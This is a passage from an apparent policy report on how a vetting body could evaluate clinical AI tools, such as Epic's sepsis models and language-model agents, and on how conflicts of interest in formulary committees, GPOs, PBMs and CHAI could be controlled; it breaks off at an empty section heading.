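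Epic and the researchers had defined sepsis differently. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician acted, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The model could therefore get credit for predicting sepsis that a doctor had already recognized. Singh didn't think Epic's analysis was wrong, but he thought its definition of sepsis wasn't the one that mattered to hospitals and patients. Before comparing scores, a reviewer should find out what each study counted as a case and how it dated the start.

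Epic released a second version in November 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) describes it as a different type of model, trained locally on a standard clinical definition of sepsis. The first multicenter test by outsiders, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, February 2026), followed 227,091 patient encounters at four large health systems. The new version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version on the same patients, and it was better at every site. Epic had reported 0.83 to 0.86, so this time its claim held up.

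That is a real improvement, and outside criticism may have contributed to it. But the evidence arrived more than three years after the release, when 731 hospitals were already using the new version. All four systems had also tuned the model on their own past patients before using it, so the study doesn't show how it performs untuned. A hospital with 20 sepsis cases a year has very little data for tuning.

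Results also depend on how researchers count. Epic's model gives each patient a new score every 15 minutes. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, many studies judge each patient by their highest score before sepsis began, but a study can also judge every score separately. The four-system study found an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92 when it judged each patient's visit as a whole, but only 0.72 to 0.83 when it judged every score by whether sepsis followed during the same hospital stay. The lower figures are closer to what a nurse who has to respond to every alert will experience.

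### How well other tools carry over

Patel and colleagues collected 22 outside evaluations of seven Epic tools, covering more than 2.3 million patients. The deterioration index, which warns that a patient on an ordinary ward may need intensive care, had a pooled AUC of 0.79, close to the 0.80 in Epic's own data. The hospital readmission tool had 0.70, against Epic's 0.73. The end-of-life tool fell from 0.89 to 0.76, but two of its three studies covered only cancer patients. The third, with more than 215,000 people aged 65 or over, found 0.82, so part of the shortfall probably comes from testing the tool on groups for which prediction is unusually difficult.

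The differences between hospitals are more worrying than the averages. In one study of seven hospitals, the deterioration index scored from 0.72 to 0.85. Across nine hospitals in one network, the first sepsis model scored from 0.54, barely better than chance, to 0.72. Testing a tool at a large system's main hospital therefore gives its other hospitals only modest reassurance.

Tools that read images have a similar record. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (2025) reviewed six models tested both at their original sites and elsewhere. All six did somewhat worse elsewhere, often because they raised more false alarms. Six is a small sample, and some tools perform well at new sites. *External Validation of an Upgraded AI Model for Screening Ileocolic Intussusception* (2025) describes software that screens children's X-rays for a type of bowel blockage. Its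 developers trained it at two hospitals, and it scored 0.85 and 0.87 at two others.

Accuracy at a new hospital still doesn't show that patients benefit. *Triple Cardiovascular Disease Detection With an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Stethoscope* (2026) reports a UK trial of an AI stethoscope that detects heart failure, irregular heart rhythm and valve disease. Researchers randomly assigned 205 general practices, with about 1.5 million registered patients, to receive the stethoscope and training or to carry on as usual. After a year, the practices with the stethoscope had not detected significantly more heart failure, according to Hinze in *Use of AI-enabled stethoscopes in primary care examined*.

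NIHR Imperial BRC's *AI-enabled stethoscopes help diagnose heart conditions in GP surgeries* gives a more hopeful figure. Patients examined with the device had nearly twice as many new diagnoses of heart failure. But doctors presumably used it when they already suspected a heart problem, which would produce some of that difference even with an ordinary stethoscope. They did nearly 13,000 examinations with it, or about one for every 54 patients registered at the practices that had it. Mihir Kelshiker, who helped lead the trial, said some practices used it less over time because it added steps and didn't connect well with their record software.

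A reviewer should grade accuracy and effect on patients separately, and say when the evidence covers only accuracy, as it usually will. *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care*, a review published in October 2026, found only 11 studies of such systems in use, five of which reported effects on patients.

### Testing on independent data

Published studies rarely compare competing products, so the reviewer may have to. The best recent example to follow comes from England's screening program for diabetic eye disease, where people grade millions of retinal photographs a year. *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy* (Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues, 2025) compared eight commercial products on photographs from 202,886 screening visits in north-east London. The researchers had no commercial interest in the products, and they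 based their standards on those that human graders already had to meet. No vendor had trained on the photographs or could see the human grades, and all the software ran in the same secure environment.

The eight products caught between 83.7% and 98.7% of the cases that needed referral, and six passed the 85% standard. All eight caught at least 95% of the most advanced cases. They differed most in false alarms, wrongly flagging between 4.3% and 61.4% of people with no visible disease. Two products each caught more than 98% of the cases needing referral, and a commissioner reading the vendors' own brochures would probably have thought them equally good, but one passed 49% of all visits on to human graders and the other 74%.

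The researchers invited 25 vendors, and eight took part. The researchers suspected that some of the others stayed away for fear of poor results, so the eight may be better than the market as a whole. A vetting body that also negotiates contracts could refuse to list any product whose vendor declines the test.

It would also have to choose the test data carefully. The London population is poor and ethnically diverse, which is a strength, but the photographs come from a well-run program with trained staff. For the ultrasound clinic, the test scans should include some that nurses took in small clinics on older machines. The results should also cover each condition separately. *AI-Assisted Chest X-Ray Interpretation in Resource-Limited Settings* (2026) describes a trial of software that researchers first checked on 1,092 past X-rays. The software found every case of air around the lung but only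 55% of partly collapsed lungs.

### One alert at two hospitals

Even a reliable test result can mean something different at a small hospital. Suppose a review finds that an alert catches 80% of patients who have a condition (its sensitivity) and stays silent for 90% of those who don't (its specificity). The table shows the expected results for 1,000 patients at a referral center, where 10% have the condition, and 1,000 at a small hospital, where 2% do.

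| Per 1,000 patients | Referral center | Small hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Have the condition | 100 | 20 |
| True alerts (80% of these) | 80 | 16 |
| Missed cases | 20 | 4 |
| Don't have the condition | 900 | 980 |
| False alerts (10% of these) | 90 | 98 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 80 of 170, or 47% | 16 of 114, or 14% |

The software is equally accurate at the referral center and the small hospital. But nurses at the referral center check about two patients for each one who is ill, while nurses at the small hospital check seven. After a few weeks, the nurses there may well start ignoring the software.

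Specificity also changes from site to site, so a reviewer can't just correct for how common the condition is. In the four-system study of Epic's second sepsis model, Wong and colleagues set each site's alert to catch 60% of cases. At MetroHealth in Cleveland, 1.8% of the patients they analyzed had sepsis, and 20% of alerts were right. Sepsis was more common at Michigan, at 4.1%, but only 13% of alerts were right. Michigan's patients were more complicated, and the model wrongly flagged 17% of those without sepsis, compared with 4% in Cleveland. Small hospitals send their most complicated patients elsewhere, so the model may raise fewer false alarms there, but the study didn't include any small rural hospitals.

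Now suppose the small hospital tries to check the 80% figure itself. It sees 1,000 patients in a year, 20 of them have the condition, and the alert catches 16. That matches the review exactly, but 20 cases are too few to say much. The Wilson interval is a standard way to work out a plausible range from a small sample. If the alert catches a share p of n cases, the 95% range is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

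If an alert catches 16 of the 20 cases a hospital sees in a year, the 95% confidence interval for the share it catches is about 58% to 92%. The hospital can't tell from that year's data whether the alert misses two cases in five or one in twelve. If 20 similar hospitals pool their 400 cases and the alert catches 320, the interval narrows to about 76% to 84%.

False alerts are much easier to measure, because the hospital has 980 patients without the condition. If the alert goes off for 98 of them, the same formula puts the false alert rate between about 8% and 12%. A small hospital can therefore learn by itself how much unnecessary work the alert causes, but it needs data from other hospitals to learn how many cases the alert misses. Missed cases are also harder to count, since someone has to search the charts for patients who had the condition but triggered no alert.

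### What pooling hides

The pooled figure of 320 out of 400 could come from 20 hospitals where the alert catches 16 of 20 cases each, or from 15 hospitals where it catches 18 of 20 and five where it catches 10 of 20. The formula gives 76% to 84% either way, although in the second case the alert misses half the patients at five hospitals.

The reviewer should publish every site's result next to the pooled one, and then judge whether the sites differ by more than chance. If the alert caught 80% of cases everywhere, one or two of the 20 hospitals would still see it catch 13 or fewer of their 20 cases by chance, and it would be a mistake to tell them that the product had failed. But there would be only about a one-in-twenty chance that any hospital would see it catch 10 or fewer, so five such hospitals would mean that something is different there. They might use another laboratory system or treat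 older patients.

Real tools vary like this. In the Epic review, at least 93% of the variation between results for each pooled tool reflected true differences rather than chance. *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms* (2025) reports how 41 models that outline brain tumors performed at 32 institutions on six continents. Most models did well at most institutions, but results were poor at several, and the top-ranked model failed on some cases even at institutions that had supplied its training data. For this reason, *TRIAGE*, a 2026 review of how to assess medical AI, calls for reporting results by site.

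With 20 cases a year per hospital, each site's own result will always be uncertain, so a practical compromise is to report results for groups of similar hospitals. Ten rural hospitals without intensive care units, for example, would have 200 cases a year. A member hospital could look up the group it most resembles. The reviewer has to choose the groups before seeing the results, or it will be tempted to define them to fit patterns that arose by chance.

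### What each site has to check, and for which version

Some questions can only be answered at each site, such as where to set an alert threshold. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the four health systems in the 2026 Epic study needed thresholds of 14, 29, 35 and 37 on a scale of 0 to 100. A hospital that copied Michigan's 14 might get far too many alerts, and one that copied Emory's 37 might miss most of its cases. A central reviewer can't supply the right threshold for each hospital, but it can provide a procedure for finding it and a person to call for help.

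The hospital also has to check that the software will get the information it needs. Epic's second sepsis model doesn't give reliable scores in a patient's first hour until a blood count is back. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis cases met the criteria in the first hour without a blood count, so the model could not have helped those patients. The share could be higher at a small hospital whose laboratory is slow at night. The American Medical Association's *AI tool evaluation guide* covers whether a tool fits the clinic's routine, whether it connects to other systems and whether the clinic can monitor it afterwards. The stethoscope trial is a good reason to ask about these early.

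A vetting body could reduce all this to a list that one person can complete in a few weeks:

1. Confirm that the hospital's patients and staff match the use in the review.
2. Check that the software receives every input it needs, including at night and on weekends.
3. Run it with the alerts hidden, count how many there would have been, and adjust the threshold.
4. Decide who will respond to an alert on each shift, and what that person will do.
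5. Send the results to the vetting body, so that they join the pool.

Finally, the review has to identify exactly what it covers. In August 2025 more than 100 organizations were still using the first version of Epic's sepsis model. Any of them could read that "the Epic model" has an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92 and not realize that this describes another product. Each review should record the version, the threshold, whether the testers tuned the model, the dates of the data and the use it covers. Members also need to know when a vendor's update makes the record out of date.

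### General-purpose models and agents

These steps assume that a product has a specific use. But staff at a hospital that licenses a general-purpose language model, the kind of AI behind a chatbot, may use it to write letters, summarize charts, translate instructions or check a dose. Nobody can list all the uses in advance, let alone test them. CHAI's card is explicitly for AI applied to a particular health use and excludes general models without one.

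A formulary committee approves a drug for certain patients and leaves other uses to an exception process. A vetting body could approve AI models for particular tasks in the same way. It might approve a model for drafting referral letters and summarizing charts, prohibit it for calculating children's doses, and ask members to report any new use that becomes common among their staff. Staff will sometimes ignore the list, as doctors do with formularies, but a clinic manager will at least know which uses somebody has tested.

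Each approved task then needs its own test. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) describes two methods. To test a chart summary, reviewers split it into single statements and check each one against the chart, which shows how often the model made something up. For open-ended answers, clinicians write a scoring guide, and then people or another language model apply it. Grading by a model is now common, and *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) covers 134 health care studies that used it. This method would let a small vetting body grade thousands of answers that it could never pay doctors to read. But the grading model may make the same mistakes as the one it grades, so clinicians should also grade a sample and report how often they agreed with it.

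High scores on medical exams are weaker evidence of clinical ability than they seem. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) argues that tests usually supply a complete history written by experts, whereas real patients give an incomplete one, and clinicians must know what to ask and when to stop. It cites a study in 16 Kenyan primary care clinics where a language model's guidance agreed with local guidelines 99% of the time. The model still gave harmful advice in 7.8% of encounters, most often about medication, and clinicians followed it fully or partly in 59% of those. They therefore acted on harmful advice in nearly one encounter in 20, although follow-up found that no patient was harmed as a result.

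The strongest evidence for clinics with few resources also comes from Kenya. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a trial that randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 facilities to work with or without a language model in their record software. The officers saw 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the group with the model and 2.0% in the other group. After adjustment, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the model, but the plausible range ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial can't show that the model helped. Reviewers found no sign that it caused harm.

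A clinic considering a similar tool could reasonably conclude that it is safe in a setting like this, where a clinician makes the decisions, and that any benefit over two weeks is likely to be modest. The result is weaker evidence about the models on sale now, which are considerably better than those of mid-2025. Randomized trials take a year or more from first patient to publication, so trials of language models will nearly always have tested an older version. Their findings about people, such as how often clinicians accept bad advice, should stay relevant for longer.

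A reviewer can check such studies against TRIPOD-LLM, a checklist of what research on language models should report, including any updates to the model and how users should handle poor or missing input. If a vendor's study omits these details, the reviewer can ask the vendor for them. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), which tested a diagnostic chatbot in a primary care clinic, includes a completed copy of the checklist.

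Agents are language models that take actions, such as booking appointments, sending messages to patients or preparing orders. A person who reads a wrong answer can catch it, but a wrong action may already have happened by the time anyone notices. The vetting body should therefore approve an agent's permissions as well as its tasks, specifying which actions the agent may take alone and which need a person's approval. It can test the agent on copies of records with patients' details removed, include requests that the agent should refuse or pass to a nurse, and count the wrong actions.

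Detecting rare errors takes many test runs. If an agent completes 300 test requests without a serious mistake, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 100. At a clinic that handles 50 requests a day, that would mean a serious mistake every two days. A cautious vetting body would begin by letting agents prepare actions for staff to approve, and members could report how often staff had to correct them. With 200 such clinics reporting, it would have 10,000 results a day.

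## Who pays the reviewer, and how conflicts of interest are controlled

Testing an AI system at many sites costs money, and the source of that money can bias the review. So can ties to the companies that sell the system, which people qualified to judge the results often have. A physician on a formulary committee who takes speaking fees from a drug manufacturer has a personal conflict of interest. A purchasing organization that depends on fees from suppliers has a structural conflict, which remains even if everyone who works there is honest.

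The usual remedies for conflicts of interest work only on individuals' conflicts. A committee can exclude a member who owns stock in a company from the discussion and vote, but if the whole organization depends on that company's money, no member is independent. Controlling this structural conflict requires changing who pays, how they pay, or who can see the payments.

### Committee members paid by manufacturers

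In 2018, NPR and the Center for Public Integrity, a nonprofit newsroom, investigated the state committees that help decide which drugs Medicaid prefers. They found that three in five doctors on the committees had received payments from drug companies (Kodjak, 2018, *Arizona Governor Issues Executive Order Following NPR Investigation*). The Center matched members' names and states with Open Payments, a federal database in which drug companies must report what they give doctors. It counted payments from August 2013 through 2017, excluding research grants. The figure could include both a doctor who accepted one free dinner and one who earned a second income from speaking.

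Connecticut Public's *Texas Tightens Disclosure Rules Following Medicaid Investigation* (2018) describes a member of Arizona's drug committee who had received more than $700,000 in perks from drugmakers and still voted on their drugs. The governor fired the member, asked for a criminal investigation and tightened the committee's rules. In Texas, a doctor recommended drugs to the state's committee without mentioning more than $181,000 in fees for speaking about them. Texas now requires anyone who comments at a meeting to name the drug companies that pay them. An AI vetting body could easily make the same mistake of applying its rules only to its own members, when a vendor can just as well influence a meeting through an expert who comes to speak.

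A Colorado member who had received more than $10,000 in perks said company lunches were a way to learn about new products that could help patients, which may well be true. Companies seek out the specialists who know most about a subject, so a committee that excluded everyone with industry ties might lose much of its expertise.

Researchers disagree about how much these ties affect votes. UCSF School of Pharmacy's *Study finds Medicaid drug selection COI policies vary, may be inadequate* (2013) cites an earlier study of hospital committees, in which members who had more contact with drug companies were more likely to request those companies' drugs. The contact may not have caused the requests, since a doctor who already likes a drug has more reason to talk to its manufacturer. Policy & Medicine's *HHS OIG Report on Medicare COI Finds Potential for Conflict* (2013) cites an analysis for the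 FDA that found no statistically significant link between advisers' financial ties and their votes. But *Disclosure, transparency, and accountability* (Grundy, Parker and colleagues, 2022) cites another analysis, in which FDA advisers were more likely to vote for a manufacturer when they had ties only to that company.

The two FDA findings are compatible if an expert who consults for five competitors has little reason to favor any one of them. If so, a radiologist who advises six imaging companies may pose less risk to an AI review than one who owns shares in a single startup. A disclosure form with only a yes-or-no question about "industry ties" would not distinguish these two radiologists.

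### How Medicare's drug committees policed themselves

The most detailed evidence on conflict rules comes from Medicare Part D, the drug coverage that private insurers provide under contract with the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS). Each insurer must have a formulary committee, run by the insurer or by a pharmacy benefit manager (PBM). At least one physician and one pharmacist on the committee must be independent of both the insurer and drug manufacturers. The average committee had 16 members in 2010, so up to 14 could legally have conflicts.

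The HHS inspector general examined these committees in *Gaps in Oversight of Conflicts of Interest in Medicare Prescription Drug Decisions* (March 2013). Investigators surveyed the committees, reviewed their documents and interviewed CMS staff. They didn't try to find actual conflicts, which Ann Maxwell, a regional inspector general, said would be difficult without inside information. The results therefore show how well the committees protected themselves against conflicts, but not how often money changed a decision. The table gives the main figures, as Policy & Medicine reported them.

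| Weakness in the committee's rules or membership | Share of committees |
|---|---|
| Did not count financial ties to manufacturers as a conflict | 7% |
| Did not count financial ties to PBMs | 33% |
| Did not count financial ties to the insurer | 52% |
| Did not count employment by the organization running the committee | 68% |
| Had such employees as members | 88% |
| Relied on members to judge whether their own interests were conflicts | 65% |
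| Relied on members to recuse themselves | 79% |

Nearly all the committees recognized the danger of drug company money, but many overlooked the financial interests of the organizations that ran them. An insurer gains when its committee favors a drug that costs the insurer less, and a PBM may gain when its committee favors one with a large rebate. Yet employees of the organization that ran the committee made up a median of 38% of the members, and 97% on one committee. More than two-thirds of the 22 committees run by PBMs didn't count a financial interest in a PBM as a conflict.

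The investigators also found 63 committees with no process for reviewing what members disclosed. About a quarter of these asked members only to sign a form stating whether they had any financial interests or conflicts, without describing them. Someone who believes that a $50,000 consulting contract has no effect on their judgment could honestly report no conflict on such a form. The investigators couldn't establish whether committees had their two independent members because, as Maxwell explained in HHS OIG's *Oversight of Medicare Prescription Drug Decisions*, the data had too many discrepancies to show who was on each committee.

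CMS replied that its own reviews of formularies already protected patients, and that a committee swayed by conflicts would produce a more expensive plan, which customers would leave. PNHP's *Medicare Part D drug program wide open to conflicts of interest*, from a group of physicians who campaign for public health insurance, points out that people choosing a plan can't look up drugs they don't yet know they will need. The criticism seems right. Customers can easily compare premiums, but they would rarely notice if a committee made a plan worse by choosing less effective drugs. A clinic choosing between two AI vetting bodies would have even less to go on, because it can't see the errors that a better reviewer would have caught.

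CMS tightened the rules in 2015. According to Policy & Medicine's *CMS Issues Final Rule on Managing Conflicts of Interests*, committees must now document how they handle conflicts, and an "objective party" must decide which interests count as conflicts and manage recusals. Members no longer judge their own conflicts. But the objective party, who can't sit on the committee, can work for the PBM, so a PBM that runs a committee can still have its own employee decide whether members' ties to the PBM are conflicts.

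The inspector general's page still lists three of its five recommendations as unimplemented. One would have CMS define PBMs as companies that could benefit from formulary decisions, and another would require safeguards for members who work for the organization that runs the committee. CMS rejected both but agreed to the third, which was to check that committees comply with the conflict rules.

### Written policies in the states and in Asia

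Nicole Nguyen and Lisa Bero of the University of California, San Francisco, compared the written rules of state Medicaid committees. The District of Columbia and 47 states had preferred drug lists, and the researchers searched official websites and contacted staff for each program's policy. Socha (2013), in *Conflicts of Interest and Medicaid Drug Selection Committees*, reports that they obtained documents from only 27 of the 48 programs, seven of which didn't address conflicts of interest. Programs that produced no document may well have had weaker rules, so the 27 probably give too favorable a picture.

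The researchers looked for 12 components of a good policy, and no state had them all. Eighteen policies required members to disclose their interests at set intervals, and 14 required them to recuse themselves. Only eight named anyone to review the disclosures, usually the committee's chair. Eight punished failure to disclose with dismissal, and four banned some relationships. Connecticut let recused members stay in the room, while UCSF's hospital committee makes them leave. Colleagues may hesitate to criticize a drug when a paid adviser to its maker is present.

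Grundy and colleagues found the same pattern in ten countries in South and South-East Asia. They studied committees that approve, select, price or buy medicines for the public, analyzing 45 policy and regulatory documents and interviewing 21 experts between September 2020 and March 2021. Policies consistently required members to disclose their interests, but gave little detail on what to declare, when to declare it, or who would evaluate it. Policies that went further usually relied on recusal and rarely required members to give up the interest.

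Conflicts of interest can also do harm by making doctors distrust the formulary. In an Indonesian study that Grundy and colleagues cite, physicians supported a national formulary in principle but often didn't follow the one they had. They had little confidence in it, partly because they suspected industry interference. The review also cites a comparison of two tax-funded health schemes in Thailand. Between 2012 and 2015, the scheme for civil servants spent four times as much per member as the universal one. It relied on expert advisers without managing their conflicts, while the universal scheme had a process for managing conflicts and used formal assessments of the evidence. Researchers attributed the gap partly to these differences. The comparison is weak evidence that conflict rules explain much of the gap, though, because civil servants may also have been older or received more generous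 care.

An AI vetting body can fix most of these weaknesses at little cost. Its disclosure form should ask for the company, the amount and the type of interest. Someone outside the review panel should decide what counts as a conflict, recused members should leave the room, and the body should publish the disclosures. It should also ask about interests that drug committees rarely see, such as patents on an algorithm or a job at a hospital that sells its own AI. Reporters could check the Medicaid doctors against Open Payments, but that database covers makers of drugs and medical devices, so a company that sells only note-taking software probably doesn't have to report what it pays doctors. The body would have to do more of its own checking of what members disclose.

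### GPO fees and the safe harbor

Suppliers pay most of the cost of running a GPO. US anti-kickback law generally bars anyone from paying to encourage purchases that federal health programs may cover. That would make the fees suppliers pay GPOs illegal, but Congress created an exemption, or safe harbor, for them in 1986 because it believed GPOs could lower costs by winning volume discounts.

To qualify, a GPO must have a written agreement with each customer. The agreement must either state that suppliers will pay fees of 3% or less of the purchase price, or specify the amount or maximum that each supplier will pay. A GPO can therefore charge more than 3% if it specifies the figure, although the 3% is often described as a cap. At least once a year, the GPO must tell each customer in writing how much it received from each supplier on that customer's purchases. GAO found that in 2012 the most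 common fee at each of the five largest GPOs was 3%, and that the average, weighted by purchases, was between 1% and 2%. Two GPOs that sold products under their own brands had charged as much as 9.9% and 11.12%.

The five GPOs collected $2.3 billion in fees from suppliers in 2012, 20% more than in 2008 after inflation. These fees made up 92% of their revenue on average, while charges to members made up about 3%. The GPOs passed on $1.6 billion, or nearly 70% of the fees, to their customers or owners, with individual GPOs passing on from 37.6% to 100%. The figures don't separate customers from owners, so a small hospital that owns no part of its GPO may get back much less than 70% of the fees on its purchases.

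Nobody outside the GPOs watches these payments closely. The inspector general can demand the fee disclosures, but in 2012 its officials told GAO that they didn't do so routinely. The GPOs set up a group in 2005 to promote good practices, with a process for suppliers' complaints. The group had never received a formal complaint, and its representatives thought this was most likely because too few suppliers knew about it.

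### What a lower price is worth to a GPO

Suppose a hospital buys $1,000,000 of supplies through a GPO that charges suppliers a 3% fee and passes 70% of it back to the hospital. The GPO then negotiates the price down by 10%.

| | Original price | 10% lower price | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital pays suppliers | $1,000,000 | $900,000 | −$100,000 |
| Suppliers pay the GPO 3% | $30,000 | $27,000 | −$3,000 |
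| GPO passes on 70% | $21,000 | $18,900 | −$2,100 |
| GPO keeps | $9,000 | $8,100 | −$900 |
| Hospital's net cost | $979,000 | $881,100 | −$97,900 |

The lower price saves the hospital $97,900 and costs the GPO $900. Few negotiators would knowingly give up $97,900 of a member's savings to protect $900, but the GPO also has to pay for the time it spends bargaining, and it earns nothing extra on this hospital if it succeeds. The fee therefore slightly favors high prices and doesn't directly reward the GPO for working to lower them.

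GPOs and some of the economists GAO interviewed reply that competition gives GPOs that reason, because a hospital that gets poor prices can switch to another GPO. In the same example, a GPO that loses the hospital loses the whole $9,000. Ignoring the cost of negotiating, it therefore does better to win the 10% price cut if failing to do so would raise the chance of losing the hospital by more than 10 percentage points. A large health system that tracks prices and receives offers from rival GPOs could easily pose such a threat. A 20-bed hospital may not, because it may not know that its prices are poor and would struggle to switch. If the GPO negotiates one price for everybody, the small hospital is protected mainly by the larger members.

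The conflict is sharper when suppliers pay different fees. Suppose one supplier charges $1,000,000 and pays a 3% fee, while another charges $980,000 for equally good products and pays 1%. If the GPO again passes 70% of the fee on to the hospital, the hospital's net cost is $979,000 with the first supplier and $973,140 with the second. But the GPO keeps $9,000 from the first and only $2,940 from the second, so it earns about three times as much from the supplier that costs the hospital more. Charging every supplier the same percentage would remove most of this incentive.

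Some hospitals already pay for purchasing help directly. A subsidiary of one large GPO charged $50,000 a year for a system that let hospitals compare prices and negotiate their own contracts. That would be only 0.05% of spending for a health system that buys $100 million of supplies a year, but it is more than the entire $30,000 fee for the hospital in the example. Some people told GAO that if Congress repealed the safe harbor, smaller hospitals would find it harder to adjust and might have to merge with larger systems.

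Taxpayers also have an interest in where the fees go. Medicare bases its payments partly on the spending hospitals report, and hospitals must subtract any money their GPO passes back from those reports. The inspector general found in 2005 that some hospitals had not subtracted all of it. According to GAO, CMS told its auditors in December 2015 to check for this.

### PBM rebates and the 2026 law

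A PBM that keeps part of the rebates it negotiates can earn more from an expensive drug than from a cheap one. Suppose one drug has a list price of $500 and a $300 rebate, of which the PBM keeps a tenth, and an equally effective drug costs $180 with no rebate. The PBM makes $30 on the first drug and nothing on the second, but the first costs the employer and patient a combined $230, or $50 more. Because the PBM also runs the formulary, it can steer patients to the more expensive drug.

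Congress limited this in a spending law signed on February 3, 2026. From 2028, PBMs that work for Medicare drug plans may earn money connected with the plans' drug use only through flat service fees. According to the law firm Mintz's *Congress Passes Landmark PBM Reform in 2026 Spending Bill*, these fees must match fair market value and can't vary with a drug's price, its rebate, its place on the formulary or the amount of business. These PBMs must also pass all rebates on to the insurer. PBMs serving employers must pass on all rebates too, but the law doesn't explicitly separate their fees from drug prices. The law doesn't directly change Medicaid, but it directs GAO to study PBM pay there.

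The Medicare section defines PBMs broadly enough to include group purchasing organizations, but its rules apply to companies acting for Medicare drug plans, such as the purchasing groups that collect rebates for PBMs. They don't cover a hospital GPO's work negotiating prices for saline and surgical gloves. Mintz's summary of the law mentions no change to the 1986 safe harbor, so the fees that fund hospital GPOs appear to be untouched.

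Flat fees remove a PBM's reward for choosing the $500 drug, but they don't require it to look for the best one. Holland (2026), in *Federal PBM Compensation Shifts*, expects PBMs to compete more on net cost, but warns that they may also narrow their formularies and make doctors seek advance approval more often. Insurers will have to do more of their own checking, which may raise premiums. PBMs could also try to recover lost Medicare income from their employer clients.

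The rule on rebates also depends on someone checking the accounts. Federal auditors reported in March 2026 that the PBM Caremark had overcharged a health plan for federal employees by more than $615 million (Modafferi, Contreras and Park, *Audit Reveals Caremark Overcharged Federal Health Plan More Than $615M*). The audit covered 2018 to 2021, so the results came more than four years after that period ended. If a program as large as the federal government's takes that long to find an overcharge, a small employer is unlikely to find one alone.

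### PBMs that sell their own drugs

A PBM has an even more obvious conflict when its parent company sells drugs. The three largest PBMs handle about 80% of US prescriptions, and each has a sister company that sells drugs under its own label. *The Private Label Biosimilar Paradox in Medicare Part D* (Novotny and Platt, 2026) describes a study in *JAMA Network Open* that found, surprisingly, that their formularies did not favor these products in the case of ustekinumab, a costly drug for psoriasis and bowel disease. Twelve versions were available in early 2026, including biosimilars, which are close copies of the original made by other companies. The average Medicare drug plan covered only 2.3 of the biosimilars.

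No Medicare plan covered the version sold by CVS Health, which owns Caremark. UnitedHealth owns both the PBM Optum Rx and the company that sold another version. That version was on the lists of 0.4% of UnitedHealth's plans.

Novotny and Platt attribute this to a recent change in how Medicare splits drug costs. Once a patient reaches the annual limit on out-of-pocket spending, the insurer now pays 60% of the drug's cost, up from 20%, and the manufacturer pays another 20%. A corporation that owns both therefore pays 80%, but only 60% if the drug comes from a rival. The companies' own versions are much more visible on formularies for commercial insurance, where manufacturers don't owe this payment.

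The study didn't test that explanation, and the net prices that would confirm it are confidential. Still, the contrast between Medicare and commercial insurance fits it well. Common ownership allowed these corporations to favor their own drugs in both markets, and they appear to have done so where it was profitable. Rules on who bears the cost can therefore change a reviewer's behavior even when its ownership stays the same. These rules can't guarantee good choices, though, because a PBM that avoids its own drug for financial reasons may be passing over a good one.

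### CHAI and the charge of capture

CHAI, which had planned the national network of testing labs, faced similar questions about its funding. Fierce Healthcare reports that founding health systems, including Duke, Mayo Clinic, Stanford and Johns Hopkins, pledged it $1.25 million. According to one startup, some startups agreed to share revenue with CHAI instead of paying a membership fee. Nobody has disclosed the terms. If CHAI recommends a company whose revenue it shares, it has much the same incentive as a GPO, but without the safe harbor's annual statement of who paid how much.

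Critics worried more about who would run the labs. In late 2024, four Republican members of Congress wrote to HHS that they were troubled by the possibility of fee-based labs made up of "companies that compete". One of them, Mariannette Miller-Meeks, had earlier objected that Google and Microsoft were founding members of CHAI and that some of its leaders worked for Mayo Clinic, which had more than 200 AI deployments. Fox's *Republicans want changes from HHS on AI assurance labs* also quotes John Halamka of Mayo Clinic Platform, one of the researchers who proposed the network, as saying of Mayo's own lab that "we test commercial algorithms and self-developed algorithms".

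A hospital that sells or develops AI and also tests its rivals' products has a conflict of interest, because it has a reason to be strict with them and may learn things about them that it could use. But large hospitals have the patient data, engineers and clinicians that testing requires, so a rule against any lab with an interest in AI would exclude most of the places able to do the testing. England's comparison of eye-screening software avoided the conflict by using researchers with no commercial interest in the products.

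The dispute became much harsher in October 2025. In *Harnessing AI to make America healthy again*, published in the Washington Examiner, Jim O'Neill, then deputy secretary of HHS, and Marty Makary, then head of the FDA, called CHAI an "unethical syndicate" and accused large technology companies and hospital systems of using it to hold back startups. They said HHS would not make taxpayers fund assurance labs. Moura (2025) reports in *Federal pushback on CHAI exposes rifts* that the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., accused CHAI of trying to build a "regulatory cartel".

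Parts of the accusation are exaggerated. O'Neill and Makary wrote that the Biden administration had given CHAI the power to regulate startups, but CHAI never had legal authority over anyone, and its network of labs never opened. It did have unusual access to the government. Two federal health officials held nonvoting seats on its board until July 2024, and HHS cited the lab proposal in its own AI plan. Not all startups were hostile to CHAI. An executive at the startup Rad AI told reporters that CHAI's standard model cards made it easier to get through hospitals' differing evaluations.

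CHAI's chief executive, Brian Anderson, replied that CHAI is not a regulator or gatekeeper but brings together hospitals, companies and patient groups that often disagree, and that it had met officials only at their request. His reply addresses the charge that CHAI had official power, but not the question of who funds it. A voluntary standard can also become very influential once a hospital accreditor adopts it, and the Joint Commission has adopted some of CHAI's guidance.

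Microsoft and Amazon left CHAI. Fierce Healthcare places their departures after the administration's criticism, but Moura reports that Amazon had already left that summer, so the criticism can't be the whole reason. Anderson said CHAI lost no health care providers and gained several, including Emory and the University of Virginia's health system. CHAI now emphasizes its role as a voice for providers, which may make it more useful to small hospitals. This shift also leaves CHAI more dependent on providers and startups for money.

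### Members, vendors, government or insurers

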